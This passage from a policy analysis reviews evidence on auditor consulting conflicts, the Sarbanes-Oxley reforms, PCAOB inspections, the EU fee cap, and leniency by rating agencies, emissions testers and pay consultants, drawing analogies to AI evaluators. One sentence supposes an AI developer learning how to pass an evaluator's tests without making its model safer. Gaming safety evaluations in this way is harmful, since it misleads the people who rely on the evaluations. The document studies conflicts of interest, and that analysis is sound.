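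Schmidt's finding suggests that lawyers expect jurors to distrust an auditor who also consulted. It is not evidence that consulting causes errors, because every company in the sample had published wrong accounts.

That expectation could protect the quality of audits, because an auditor who knows that a large consulting contract will look terrible in court has a reason to be especially careful with that client. In the earlier calculation, consulting would raise both the value of the client and the damage exposure would do to the auditor. This might partly explain why so many American studies find no harm on average. If so, their results depend on the threat of lawsuits and would not hold in a field where nobody can sue the checker.

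### What the reviews conclude

In a meta-analysis of many studies, *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* (2012), Habib found that higher non-audit fees were associated with lower-quality financial reporting. The correlation was only 0.02, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all companies paid high fees and half had poor accounts, a correlation of 0.02 would mean that 51% of the high-fee companies had poor accounts, compared with 49% of the others.

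Habib also grouped the studies by what they measured and found that high fees were associated with more earnings manipulation, fewer going-concern opinions and a weaker response from investors. But the studies used such different measures that Habib thought it was hard to draw reliable conclusions from the combined figure.

A broader review by Quick and colleagues covered 124 articles published between 1985 and 2022. Only five of these appeared before 2000, because few countries then required companies to disclose the fees. Quick and colleagues concluded that the research does not clearly show that non-audit services actually harm audits, but mostly shows that they damage people's perception of audits. They also found that tax work causes fewer problems than other consulting.

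The two reviews disagree less than they appear to. A very small average effect will be statistically significant in some studies but not in many others, so a reviewer who goes through them one by one will call the results mixed. A meta-analysis can detect the effect by pooling the studies.

Other reviewers disagree even about what the older studies found. *Is non-audit services a suitable proxy for auditor independence* (2012) describes research from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as mostly finding harm and later research as mostly finding none. Koh and colleagues, reviewing much the same older research, judged that the evidence mostly pointed to no harm. They also said that only Frankel and colleagues had found a negative relation between non-audit services and earnings quality in the 2000 and 2001 data, and only in a few of several tests.

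A simple count of studies could mislead because journals may have favored null results on this question, whereas the usual worry is that they leave such results out. Jere Francis wrote that the "accounting establishment was upset" by the work of Frankel and colleagues. As Habib quotes him, he believed that some academics were sympathetic to publishing papers that refuted it. Leading accounting journals rarely print replications or studies that find no effect, yet they printed several in this case. Francis was hardly hostile to the profession, having told the SEC in 2000 that he saw no evidence of auditors favoring large clients, so his remark carries some weight. It doesn't make the replications wrong, since their objection about company performance has to be judged on its merits.

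### What the averages can hide

The most basic problem with these studies is that companies choose whether to buy consulting from their auditors. A company that wants reliable accounts may hire its auditor to improve its systems, which would make consulting look good. A company going through a difficult merger will buy a lot of advice and have unusual accruals, which would make consulting look bad. And a company with something to hide may avoid buying consulting from its auditor because people find it suspicious.

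Researchers have tried to address this problem in two ways. Larcker and Richardson describe work by Antle and others, who estimated fees and accruals together so that each could affect the other. With this method, higher non-audit fees were associated with smaller discretionary accruals in 2,443 British company-years, and a sample of 1,430 American companies gave similar results. The method works only if researchers correctly identify something that changes fees without directly changing accruals, which is hard. Koh and colleagues instead compared each year's accounts with the previous year's fees. But they also assume that consulting jobs last for years and fees change slowly. If so, last year's fees reflect the same choices as this year's.

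The fee categories are another weakness. In 2001 companies reported audit fees, fees for financial information systems and all other fees. Cato Institute's *Can Fee Disclosure Be Trusted?* points out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led to four categories with less precise guidelines, and that companies could then reclassify the fees they had paid in 2002. A comparison of two companies' non-audit fees doesn't mean much if they classified the same work differently.

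The measures of audit quality are also noisy. A company can meet its forecast because it had a good year, and a company that misses by a wide margin may still have manipulated its accounts heavily. This kind of noise usually makes a real effect look smaller than it is, so the true correlation is probably somewhat larger than Habib's 0.02.

More importantly, consulting can ruin a few audits even if its average effect is close to zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,500 companies buy a lot of consulting and 1,500 buy little, and that consulting corrupts 1% of the audits in the first group, leaving 15 companies with seriously false accounts. If each of the 15 inflates its accruals by 5% of assets, the average for the whole group rises by only 0.05% of assets. If accruals normally vary by about 10% of assets between companies, chance alone would typically produce a difference of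 about 0.37% between the two groups, too much for a comparison of averages to reveal the 15 frauds.

Because only 8.5% of the sample showed a problem, Larcker told Knowledge at Wharton that lawmakers should not write a law to stop something that only a small number of people do. But many sensible laws are about rare behavior, and their value depends on how the damage from the rare cases compares with the burden of restricting everybody else. Slightly generous estimates of unpaid bills at 1,000 companies may do less harm than one Enron. Studies of average accruals can rule out that consulting corrupts most audits, but they are much less informative about rare disasters.

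Comparing one client with another also misses any harm that consulting does to all of an auditor's clients. If a firm's best people and its managers' attention go to consulting, audits will suffer even for companies that buy none of it, and audit quality may not differ between heavy and light buyers. Research by Beardsley and colleagues, summarized in *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows* (2020), suggests that such distraction occurs.

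## What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The fee studies mostly compare companies that were under the same rules. In 2002 Congress changed the rules by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. If consulting had been making audits worse, audits should have improved afterwards. But Congress also changed how companies hire their auditors and set up a body to inspect audit firms. Most of the biggest accounting firms had also sold or were selling their consulting businesses anyway.

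### The SEC's rule of 2000

In 1981, consulting brought in 13% of the revenue of the largest US accounting firms. By 1999 it brought in about half, or more than $15 billion a year for the five biggest. The accountants' professional body had published a guide called *Make Audits Pay*, which explained how auditors could become "business advisers" to the companies they audited and described such an adviser as "a client advocate".

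In *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000), the SEC worried both that auditors would depend on clients for income and that they would end up auditing their own work. An auditor who values a client's property, for instance, is unlikely to question that figure in a later audit, even if the fee for the valuation was small.

Opponents replied that clients already paid for their own audits, so Congress must have accepted this sort of conflict when it left auditing to private firms. The SEC answered that Congress's tolerance of one unavoidable conflict was no reason to allow every other one. Opponents argued more convincingly that the amounts were small. Consulting for audit clients brought in only about 10% of the big firms' revenue, and in 1999 only 4.6% of those clients paid more for consulting than for the audit, though that share had more than tripled in two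 years.

After nearly 3,000 letters and four days of hearings, the SEC decided against a complete ban. It restricted a few services and required most listed companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. Mondaq's *The SEC's New Rules on Auditor Independence* calls the result a compromise with some of the largest firms, since the SEC had at first favored outright bans. The Cato Institute argues that the SEC backed down mainly because it lacked evidence that consulting compromises auditors, and that it then used disclosure to pressure companies into buying less consulting from them.

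Auditors had until August 5, 2002 to stop the valuation and internal audit work that the SEC had restricted. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which added its own restrictions, became law six days earlier, on July 30. The effects of the two sets of restrictions are therefore nearly impossible to separate.

### What Congress banned and what it left alone

Section 201 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, usually called SOX, makes it illegal for an accounting firm to sell a listed company any of these services while auditing it:

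- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- valuations, and opinions on whether the price of a deal is fair
- actuarial work, such as estimating what a pension plan will cost
- internal auditing
- management or human resources work
- stockbroking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

The new regulator may add to the list of banned services and exempt individual cases. The bans depend on the type of service, not its price, so a small bookkeeping job is illegal while a very large tax job may be allowed. This makes sense if the main danger is that auditors will check their own work or act as part of management. The bans do less to keep an auditor from depending on a client's money.

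Under section 202, the company's audit committee must approve any other service in advance, including tax work, and the company must tell investors. Services that nobody recognized as non-audit work when the job began are exempt from advance approval if they cost no more than 5% of what the company pays its auditor that year, but the committee must still approve them before the audit ends.

Section 301 makes the audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling the auditor's disagreements with management. Committee members must be independent directors and can't accept consulting fees from the company. This partly shifts the choice of auditor from managers to investors, a change that made auditors more honest in Mayhew and Pike's laboratory markets. But the committee's effectiveness depends on its members, and Enron also had an audit committee.

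The related section 204 addresses a failure at Enron, where Andersen's staff had doubts that they never took to the board. Auditors must now tell the audit committee which alternative accounting treatments they discussed with management and which one they themselves preferred.

Two other sections of the Act are meant to keep auditors and managers from getting too close. Under section 203, the partners who lead and review a company's audit have to leave that client after five years, though the firm can stay indefinitely. Under section 206, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or senior finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. An audit partner who wants to become a client's finance chief therefore has to wait a year, or the firm will lose the client. That wait is fairly short, and the rule doesn't cover less senior jobs.

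Congress still let auditors do most kinds of tax work for the companies they audit. In 2005 the new regulator restricted some of it, including work on the most aggressive tax shelters. Accounting firms may also consult without limit for companies they don't audit. The company being audited still pays for the audit, though its managers no longer choose the auditor.

### A regulator for auditors

Title I created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for their work and punishes violations. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years.

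Congress also tried to limit the PCAOB's own conflicts of interest. Its five members work full time and can't share in an accounting firm's profits, and exactly two of them must be current or former certified accountants. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. It can't keep the fines it collects, which pay for accounting scholarships. It therefore gains nothing financially from going easy on a firm or from fining one.

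The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is less independent of the government. The SEC has to approve its rules and budget, can change the penalties it imposes, and can remove a member for cause.

### Companies stopped buying consulting from their auditors

*Eighteen Year Review of Audit & Non-Audit Fee Trends* (Whalen and Manyak, 2020) covers 1,781 fairly large listed companies that disclosed their fees every year from 2002 to 2019. The table shows how much of what these companies paid their auditors was for work other than the audit. The second column of figures also includes "audit-related" services, which are close to auditing but not part of it, such as checking the accounts of a company's pension plan.

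| Year | Non-audit share of all fees | Share including audit-related services |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 37.6% | 50.7% |
| 2005 | 12.1% | 21.8% |
| 2019 | 9.6% | 18.4% |

Part of the fall in these percentages came from audits becoming more expensive. Section 404 of SOX requires managers to assess the company's internal controls, and auditors of larger companies have to give their own opinion on them. Audit fees rose from $388 per million dollars of company revenue in 2003 to $563 in 2004, when this requirement took effect. But spending on non-audit services also fell, from $272 per million dollars of revenue in 2002 to $74 in 2006.

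The decline has continued more slowly since then. Across a broader group of companies, non-audit services fell from 11.8% of all fees in 2012 to 8.9% in 2021, according to Accounting Today's *Audit fees recovering from COVID drop*. Audit Analytics' *Twenty Year Review of Audit & Non-Audit Fee Trends Report* lists the 2021 share as the lowest in 20 years.

Consulting fell more than these totals show, since they include tax work. Lisic, Myers and colleagues found in *Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality?* (2019) that services other than auditing and tax made up 25.9% of what listed clients paid their auditors before SOX and 1.4% afterwards.

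So the law, together with the disclosure rule and the scandals, nearly ended the arrangement that worried the SEC, but it did not end consulting by accounting firms. Of the five big firms, Ernst & Young, KPMG, Andersen and PwC sold or spun off their consulting businesses between 2000 and 2002, and only Deloitte kept its own. Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC later rebuilt theirs, partly because they were no longer bound by agreements not to compete with the businesses they had sold. Accounting Today's *Governance and leadership dynamics in accounting firms needs scrutiny* reports that consulting made up an average of 49% of the four remaining big firms' revenue in 2023, compared with 27% for auditing and 24% for tax.

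### Why the effect of the ban is hard to isolate

In the data that Lisic and colleagues used, companies later corrected 15.0% of annual accounts from before SOX and 11.6% of those from after it. We can't attribute this drop to the ban on consulting because there are too many other possible causes.

Chief executives and finance chiefs had to certify their companies' accounts personally, and could lose bonuses if misconduct led to a correction. Auditors had to examine internal controls and have their own files inspected. Andersen's collapse had just shown other audit firms that a scandal could destroy them. The end of the stock market boom had also changed the mood of managers and investors. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a few firms dominated the audit market during the two decades of the partial ban, and people continued to move between auditors and their clients. These problems could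 have hidden a benefit of the ban.

The researchers in Gujarat also made several changes at once, but they could compare factories in the new system with factories left in the old one. Congress imposed nearly all of SOX on nearly all listed companies, so no comparable American companies remained under the old rules.

One way around this is to look at the companies that the change affected most. Lisic and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Krishnan and others, which found that companies whose non-audit fees fell most after SOX tended to have larger unusual accruals before it. This fits the idea that consulting had been a problem at those companies, but mergers or rapid growth could again explain both the consulting and the accruals.

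The PCAOB's later restrictions on tax services came closest to testing a ban by itself. Some companies had been buying a lot of tax work from their auditors and had to cut back, while others had little to cut. Lisic and colleagues report that Lennox (2016) compared the two groups and found no change in misstatements, in tax misstatements specifically, or in going-concern opinions. This is much better evidence than a comparison of years before and after a law, but it concerns the service that already had the best record. It suggests that restricting tax work achieved little, and doesn't show whether it was useful to stop auditors from designing their clients' accounting systems.

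### Consulting fees that auditors hoped to earn

Researchers may also have been looking at the wrong fees. An auditor has a reason to be agreeable when it hopes to win a big consulting contract, as well as when it already has one to lose. Fee data would make the first case look harmless, because the client is not yet paying for much besides the audit.

Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future nonaudit service fees and audit quality*, looked for clients like this by studying companies that bought relatively little from their auditor in one year and considerably more in the next. They checked for two signs of manipulated earnings in the first year. One was discretionary accruals, adjusted for company performance roughly as Ashbaugh and colleagues had recommended. The other was classification shifting, in which a company labels ordinary running costs as one-off costs. This leaves its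 final profit unchanged but makes its regular business look more profitable.

Before SOX, companies that were about to buy more consulting showed more signs of earnings manipulation. The effect was especially strong where managers had powerful incentives to adjust earnings. Causholli and colleagues think this may be partly because accounting firms paid partners more for selling more services to their audit clients.

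The study can't show that anyone promised consulting work in return for a lenient audit, and a planned acquisition could explain both the odd accounts and the later fees. The auditor also couldn't have known exactly what the client would buy, so the next year's fees are only a rough measure of what it hoped to earn. Still, the result helps explain how so many studies of current fees could find no effect even if consulting was affecting audits. It also shows a weakness in the disclosure rule, because investors see last year's fees but not what the auditor hopes to earn next year.

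Blay and Geiger (2013) applied a similar idea to going-concern opinions after SOX and found that auditors were less likely to warn about distressed companies that went on to pay them higher fees. Causation could easily run the other way here, because a company that gets a warning may run short of money and spend less on its auditor the next year. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that SOX removed the incentive to please clients, who still pay for the audit.

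SOX reduced the amount of consulting an auditor could sell to an audit client. A firm that wants to sell a company a lot of consulting now has to give up the audit, or not bid for it. This limits companies' choice of auditor, as there are only four very large firms. After PwC bought the consulting firm Booz in 2014, Hillshire Brands, a food company, had to replace PwC as its auditor because Hillshire had a contract with Booz.

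### Consulting for companies that the firm doesn't audit

When the big firms rebuilt their consulting businesses, they sold mainly to companies they did not audit. This removed the direct conflict, but the firms could still become distracted or get used to pleasing clients.

Lisic and colleagues tested whether companies were more likely to misstate their accounts when their audit firm earned a larger share of its revenue from consulting. They studied 46,864 company-years from 2000 to 2013 and counted accounts as misstated if the company later corrected them. They adjusted for how much consulting each company bought from its own auditor.

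Before SOX, if consulting's share of an audit firm's revenue rose by 33 percentage points, the odds that a client's accounts were misstated rose by about 48%. For a client with a 15% risk, the risk would rise to about 21%. After SOX, a 28-point increase changed the odds by less than 1%. Investors seem to have noticed the difference. Before SOX, share prices responded less to the earnings of companies whose auditors did a lot of consulting, but afterwards there was no significant link between consulting and how prices responded.

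These results suggest that consulting does harm when a firm sells it to the companies it audits, and little or none when it sells to others. That would strongly support the rule Congress chose if the evidence from before SOX were stronger. The roughly 11,000 company-years from before SOX come from only a few years, and all clients of the same audit firm in a given year share one figure for consulting revenue. Most of them were clients of a handful of large firms. When Lisic and colleagues averaged the clients of each audit firm into one observation a year, the harm before SOX was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to very small firms, where a single bad client greatly changes the average. The result became significant again when they left out the small firms, but that analysis had only 23 observations from before SOX.

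The results also do not rule out all harm after SOX. Lisic and colleagues calculated that, within their margin of error, moving from an audit firm that does fairly little consulting to one that does a fairly large amount could raise a company's chance of a misstatement by at most 0.69 percentage points. The same calculation for the period before SOX gives an upper limit of 1.3 points, about twice as high.

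But they also found that, after SOX, companies that bought more of the still-legal consulting from their own auditors had more misstatements, and investors reacted less to their earnings. Paterson and Valencia found a similar link in 2011, and it was stronger for one-off audit-related jobs than for regular ones. One-off jobs often accompany unusual events, such as acquisitions, that make accounts harder to get right, but auditors may also have to work harder to win these jobs.

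### Distraction and useful expertise

The kind of consulting seems to matter as well as who buys it. In *The revival of large consulting practices at the Big 4*, Donelson, Ege and colleagues (2020) studied the four big firms' 63 purchases of consulting firms between 2007 and 2015. The acquired firms' staff generally moved into the buyer's local audit offices, so the researchers focused on the buyer's office in the city where the acquired firm had its headquarters. They compared the change in severe misstatements among that office's audit clients with the change at other offices over the same period.

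Severe misstatements became more likely after an office took in consultants whose work had nothing to do with auditing, and less likely when their work was relevant, as with data analytics. Maksymov (2020), one of the researchers, describes interviews with 17 audit partners and directors that suggest why. Office leaders had to spend time settling in the new staff, and sometimes asked audit partners to help the consultants win business. This could pull partners away from their audits and make the office more commercial. Consultants with relevant expertise caused the same disruption, but auditors could also ask them for help.

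These comparisons are more convincing than comparisons of whole firms, because the purchases happened in different cities and years. A change in the law or the economy would usually affect the other offices too. But an accounting firm chooses what to buy and where, so it might buy data experts for an office that it was already improving.

Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021), in *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality*, tested distraction in another way. They added up the non-audit fees each local office received from all its audit clients and checked how often those clients later corrected their accounts, using 29,502 observations from 2005 to 2015. Clients of offices that sold a lot of non-audit services had more misstatements, even when the clients themselves bought very little.

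This is hard to explain as an effort to protect consulting income earned from the audited client, and fits better with an office paying too little attention to auditing. Imdieke put the threshold for lower quality at about one quarter of an office's fees from audit clients. That is a useful warning sign, but offices differ too much for it to serve as a safe limit.

Besides distraction, another possible explanation is pressure on audit fees. In an earlier study of 561 audit offices, described in Mendoza College of Business' *When fee-pressured audit offices focus on non-audit services, financial statements suffer*, Beardsley and others found that offices facing pressure to lower their audit fees tended to sell more non-audit services, and that audit quality then suffered. These offices might be doing worse audits partly because they charge less for them. If so, stopping them from selling other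 services could leave them with even less money for auditing.

A ban on consulting for audit clients would not prevent this kind of harm if the firm could still consult for other companies. Giving auditors their own managers, budgets and promotions may help, as may limiting the size of the consulting business, though a complete separation would deprive auditors of some useful expertise.

### The evidence on inspections

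Inspection is easier to study than most of SOX because it did not reach every auditor at the same time. Some foreign governments, for instance, refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern opinions and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

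Countries that keep inspectors out may differ from others in ways that also affect audits, but American evidence supports the same conclusion. Inspections began at different times for different companies, and *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) uses this to estimate their effect. Share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings once inspection had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

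Inspectors can also change what auditors pay attention to. In 2010 and 2011 the PCAOB found deficiencies in how auditors were checking internal controls, and it published a report on them in December 2012. Whalen and Manyak found that auditors judged controls ineffective at 4.2% of companies for 2012 and at 6.7% for 2016, and they attribute the increase partly to the PCAOB. Controls are unlikely to have suddenly worsened at so many companies. Audit fees rose over the same period, presumably because auditors were doing more work.

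The case for inspection therefore seems stronger than the case for the consulting ban, but inspection is also easier to test, so the ban was not necessarily useless. The two may also work better together, since an inspector can check an auditor's files but will have trouble detecting a slightly generous judgment by an auditor who wants a consulting contract.

### The European Union's fee cap

The European Union passed its own restrictions in 2014, and they took effect in 2016. They ban auditors of banks, insurers and listed companies from selling those clients a list of services. The list overlaps heavily with the American one but goes further on tax. Member states may still allow some tax and valuation work that has little or no effect on the accounts. The EU also requires companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years, whereas SOX only requires the audit partners to change.

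The EU also capped what auditors can charge for the other services they may still legally sell to audit clients. An auditor that has sold a client such services for three years in a row can then charge no more for them than 70% of its average audit fee over those years. If a company paid $0.8 million, $1 million and $1.2 million for its audits, an average of $1 million, the auditor could charge it at most $0.7 million for other services.

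This cap is loose by American standards. Non-audit services could still make up 41% of what the company pays its auditor ($0.7 million out of $1.7 million), more than the average American share in 2002. The cap would only affect the heaviest buyers of these services, such as Enron. If Enron's audit fee had been $25 million in each of the previous three years, the cap would have been $17.5 million, well below the $27 million it paid Andersen for consulting. But Andersen's $5.7 million of advice on the LJM and related partnerships would have been below the cap. A cap limits what an auditor earns from advice but doesn't stop it from checking its own work, so the EU also needed the list of bans.

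The cap also ignores how much the auditor depends on the client, a flaw Larcker and Richardson found in the fee ratio. The EU has a separate rule for this dependence. If one client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for three years in a row, the firm must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards, which can include a review by another auditor. For a small firm with a few large clients, that rule probably matters more than the 70% cap.

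Researchers have trouble measuring the cap's effect, much as they do with SOX, because the same EU reform also introduced the bans and required companies to change audit firms.

### The PCAOB under pressure

The American list of banned services is still in force, though the SEC loosened some other independence rules in 2020, including those on an auditor's dealings with companies that share an owner with its client. Members of Congress proposed abolishing the PCAOB in 2025. The SEC nevertheless approved the PCAOB's budget, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*, and the PCAOB continued to operate with the stated purpose of "refocusing on [its] core mission".

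The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and Accounting Today's *SEC and PCAOB enforcement falls sharply* reports that its fines for faulty auditing fell by half, to $17.6 million. Both the PCAOB and the SEC had changed leaders, and Ho's *Audit enforcement actions fall sharply in 2025* describes new enforcement philosophies at both, so a sudden improvement in auditors' behavior is probably not the main reason for the decline.

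Punishment is only part of the PCAOB's work, so fewer fines don't necessarily mean weaker inspections. But inspectors have less influence if firms expect little to happen after a bad result. If inspection produced much of the improvement in audits since 2002, they could get worse again even with the ban on consulting fully in place.

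## Evidence from rating agencies and other private inspectors

Auditors of listed American companies face inspections and the risk of lawsuits, and the law bars them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Other private inspectors have more freedom. Credit rating agencies, executive pay consultants and garages that test car emissions can sell other services to the people they check or to others with an interest in the result. These inspectors may resemble AI evaluators more closely than auditors do, and researchers can sometimes measure their mistakes better.

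### Rating agencies in India

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, on a scale from AAA down to D, for default. The borrower usually pays for the rating and wants it to be high. Agencies also sell borrowers advice on managing risk and restructuring debt, and for a fee some will tell a company what rating it could expect after a merger. In 2001 Robin Monro-Davies, then head of the rating agency Fitch, said that Fitch had considered selling this last service and had seen potential conflicts. If an agency guarantees a company a AAA rating, he said, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards". Fitch began selling the service the following year.

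In 2010, India's securities regulator made rating agencies publish which issuers also bought other services from them. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures to study the ratings of 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015. During that period, 473 of the companies bought other services from an agency that rated them.

Companies that bought consulting had ratings about three notches higher than those of other companies, after adjusting for industry. This gap alone isn't evidence of bias, because safer companies bought far more consulting. The buyers received 31% of AAA ratings but less than 1% of ratings below investment grade, which covers safer debt rated BBB− or higher.

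To separate favoritism from real differences between companies, Baghai and Becker compared the ratings a company received in the same year from an agency that sold it other services and one that didn't. The company's true strength is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the agency that sold the services gives a higher rating. They also adjusted for some agencies being more generous than others to every company. The agency that sold other services rated the company about 0.3 notches higher, and ratings rose with the amount the company paid. Researchers who study audit fees can't make this comparison because a company normally has only one auditor at a time.

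A difference of 0.3 notches is small, but it may matter more for companies rated near an important threshold. Indian mutual funds, for instance, are not allowed to buy debt rated below BBB−. Baghai and Becker looked separately at companies that had received differing ratings, including one just below such a threshold from an agency that sold them no advice. Agencies that did sell these companies advice rated them about one notch higher, which could be enough to cross the threshold. But Baghai and Becker warn that choosing companies because one of their ratings was low could exaggerate the gap.

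### Favoritism or better information

An agency learns more about a company by advising it, but this would not normally raise ratings on average, because the agency should learn bad news as well as good. However, a company with hidden strengths might buy advice partly so that the agency will discover them. The advice might also make the company safer in ways that other agencies are slow to notice. If the higher ratings were deserved for either reason, companies that bought advice should default no more often than others with the same rating.

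Among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services from the rating agency were about one percentage point more likely to default within the next year. That difference is substantial given the average default rate of 3.8%, and it counts against the idea that the agencies simply had better information about these companies.

The evidence on defaults is less secure than the evidence on ratings. A company's default record is the same whichever agency rated it, so Baghai and Becker had to compare different companies. No company rated AA or higher defaulted, and about two thirds of the ratings that came with other services were in that range, so the finding depends on the remaining third. Below investment grade, companies that bought other services had a default rate about 12 percentage points higher, but fewer than 50 observations there involved a buyer. In the strictest test,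 which compared only companies with the same rating from the same agency in the same year, buyers still defaulted more often, but the amount they had paid was no longer significantly linked to default.

Baghai and Becker also can't tell whether the agencies favored their clients or the clients outwitted the agencies. A company that hires an agency's consultants may learn how the agency's rating models work and how to look safer than it is. Either way the rating misleads investors, but the remedies differ, because clients could outwit an agency even if all its analysts were honest. Similarly, an AI developer could learn from an evaluator's advisers how to pass the evaluator's tests without making its model safer.

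The Indian agencies already disclosed their consulting clients and sold consulting through separate subsidiaries, with firewalls meant to protect rating analysts from commercial pressure. These common safeguards may have reduced the bias, but they did not eliminate it.

It is also possible that consulting influences ratings only because it brings agencies revenue. Baghai and Becker accept that their results don't necessarily show that it has a special role, and other researchers have found that agencies give higher ratings to large issuers and to those that bring them more business. However, Butler and Cornaggia found no significant link between fees and ratings in a small sample of American bonds, though they had too little data to rule one out.

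### Emissions tests at repair shops

In New York State, licensed private businesses test whether cars' emissions controls work. The state sets the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so a station earns little from each one. But most stations also service and repair cars, and the owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could expect to spend more than $2,200 a year on service and repairs. A station therefore has good reason to pass a faulty car to keep its owner as a customer.

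*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) had found a similar pattern in California, where customers were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

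If inspection stations are lenient because they fear losing customers, they should be more lenient when customers can easily go elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues found that each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. Since 7% of cars failed, this means that for each additional station, slightly more than one in a hundred cars that would otherwise have failed got through.

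The effect is small, but three other findings make cheating a likely explanation:

- The 442 stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars and utility vehicles, did not become more lenient when there were other stations nearby.
- Competition had a larger effect on the results of older cars, which were easier to fake. A mechanic could erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before the test, and the rules for newer cars made this trick harder.
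- Competition had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

*Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, gives a more striking sign of manipulation. When a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

These studies show that the hope of future business can corrupt a test, but they don't isolate the effect of selling repairs, because they compare stations with more or fewer competitors, or results before and after a rule change. Pierce and Toffel (2013) came closer in *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, which uses millions of tests to examine how a station's other products and services affect its strictness. They found that some combinations of services, and some forms of governance, reduce the problem. Their explanations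 include reputation, customer loyalty and the fact that government penalties hurt some businesses more than others. A station with a large business besides testing may have more customers to please but also more to lose from a scandal. DeAngelo made much the same argument about audit firms with many clients.

Competition complicates that argument, because each firm has more reason to be lenient when clients can choose among many firms. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence of this among rating agencies too, where Becker and Milbourn found that a third agency's entry raised ratings.

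### Consultants who advise on executive pay

About 90% of large American companies use consultants to advise on chief executive pay. The same consulting firm may also run the company's pension plan or employee benefits under contracts that the chief executive ultimately controls. The consultant might then recommend generous pay to keep those contracts.

*Executive pay and "independent" compensation consultants* (Murphy and Sandino, 2010) found that chief executives in the United States and Canada earned more at companies where the pay consultant also sold other services. In Canada, pay was also higher when the fees for other services were large compared with the fees for pay advice. But American chief executives earned more when the consultant worked for the board than for management, the opposite of what Murphy and Sandino expected.

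Brian Cadman, Mary Ellen Carter and Stephen Hillegeist studied 755 large American companies that used pay consultants in 2006. They found no consistent evidence that consultants with conflicts of interest led to higher pay, or to pay that depended less on performance. When the SEC proposed requiring companies to disclose consultants' fees, Carter (2009) sent the agency the study and wrote that worries about independence "may be overstated".

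The study could easily have missed a real effect. Companies did not yet have to publish consultants' fees, so the researchers relied on indirect signs, such as whether a company chose to mention that its consultant did other work. In data that two consulting firms privately gave them, the correlation between this sign and the relative size of the fees for other work was only 0.23. Cadman, Carter and Hillegeist also describe a 2008 version of Murphy and Sandino's paper as finding no effect, as they did. The published version found one, so the result may depend on the method of analysis.

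From 2010, companies had to disclose a pay consultant's fees if the consultant also sold them more than $120,000 of other services. Some pay consultants left the large consulting firms and set up specialist firms that sold only pay advice. Cambridge Judge Business School (2014) reported that companies that switched to these specialists paid their chief executives about 10% more than companies that stayed with consultants selling several services. If cross-selling were the main problem, the companies that switched should have lowered their chief executives' pay.

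*Do Compensation Consultants Enable Higher CEO Pay?*, by Jenny Chu, Jonathan Faasse and Raghavendra Rau, argues that the disclosure rule separated companies that had probably used consultants to justify excessive pay from those that wanted sound advice. Companies of the first kind could avoid disclosing embarrassing fees by hiring a specialist. The specialist would have no pension contract to protect but would still want to be rehired. The paper doesn't conclude that specialist advice causes high pay.

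A more recent study, *Compensation Consultants* (Chacon, Gordon and Yore, 2025), suggests that the wish to be rehired can also keep consultants honest. In its sample of 6,230 company-years from 2007 to 2014, more than one company in five changed its consultant each year. Boards were more likely to replace a consultant after the chief executive had received unusually high pay, though this tendency was weaker when the chief executive was powerful. After a change of consultant, the chief executive's pay fell by about $213,700 at companies that had been overpaying.

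Chacon and colleagues define overpaying as paying an executive more than a statistical model predicts, so they could mistake an unusually valuable executive for an overpaid one. Models of accruals have a similar weakness, since they can flag an unusual business as a dishonest one. The result is still consistent with the findings from laboratory markets, where auditors became more honest when investors controlled the hiring.

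### Cheap mistakes and measurable results

Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, review studies of auditors and other private inspectors. They conclude that inspectors tend to be more lenient when they can sell other services to the firm they inspect. Most reviews of the accounting studies reach a less firm conclusion. Inspectors outside accounting may do more harm because they have less to lose by being lenient, but the harm they do may also be easier to detect.

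| Checker | What leniency puts at risk | What researchers can measure | Evidence that other business does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agencies | Reputation and, occasionally, a lawsuit | Differences between agencies, and defaults | Fairly clear, but small on average |
| Emissions stations | The license to test cars | Pass rates for similar cars | Clear for the wish to keep customers; depends on the services |
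| Pay consultants | Reputation and the client | Pay compared with a model's prediction | Mixed |
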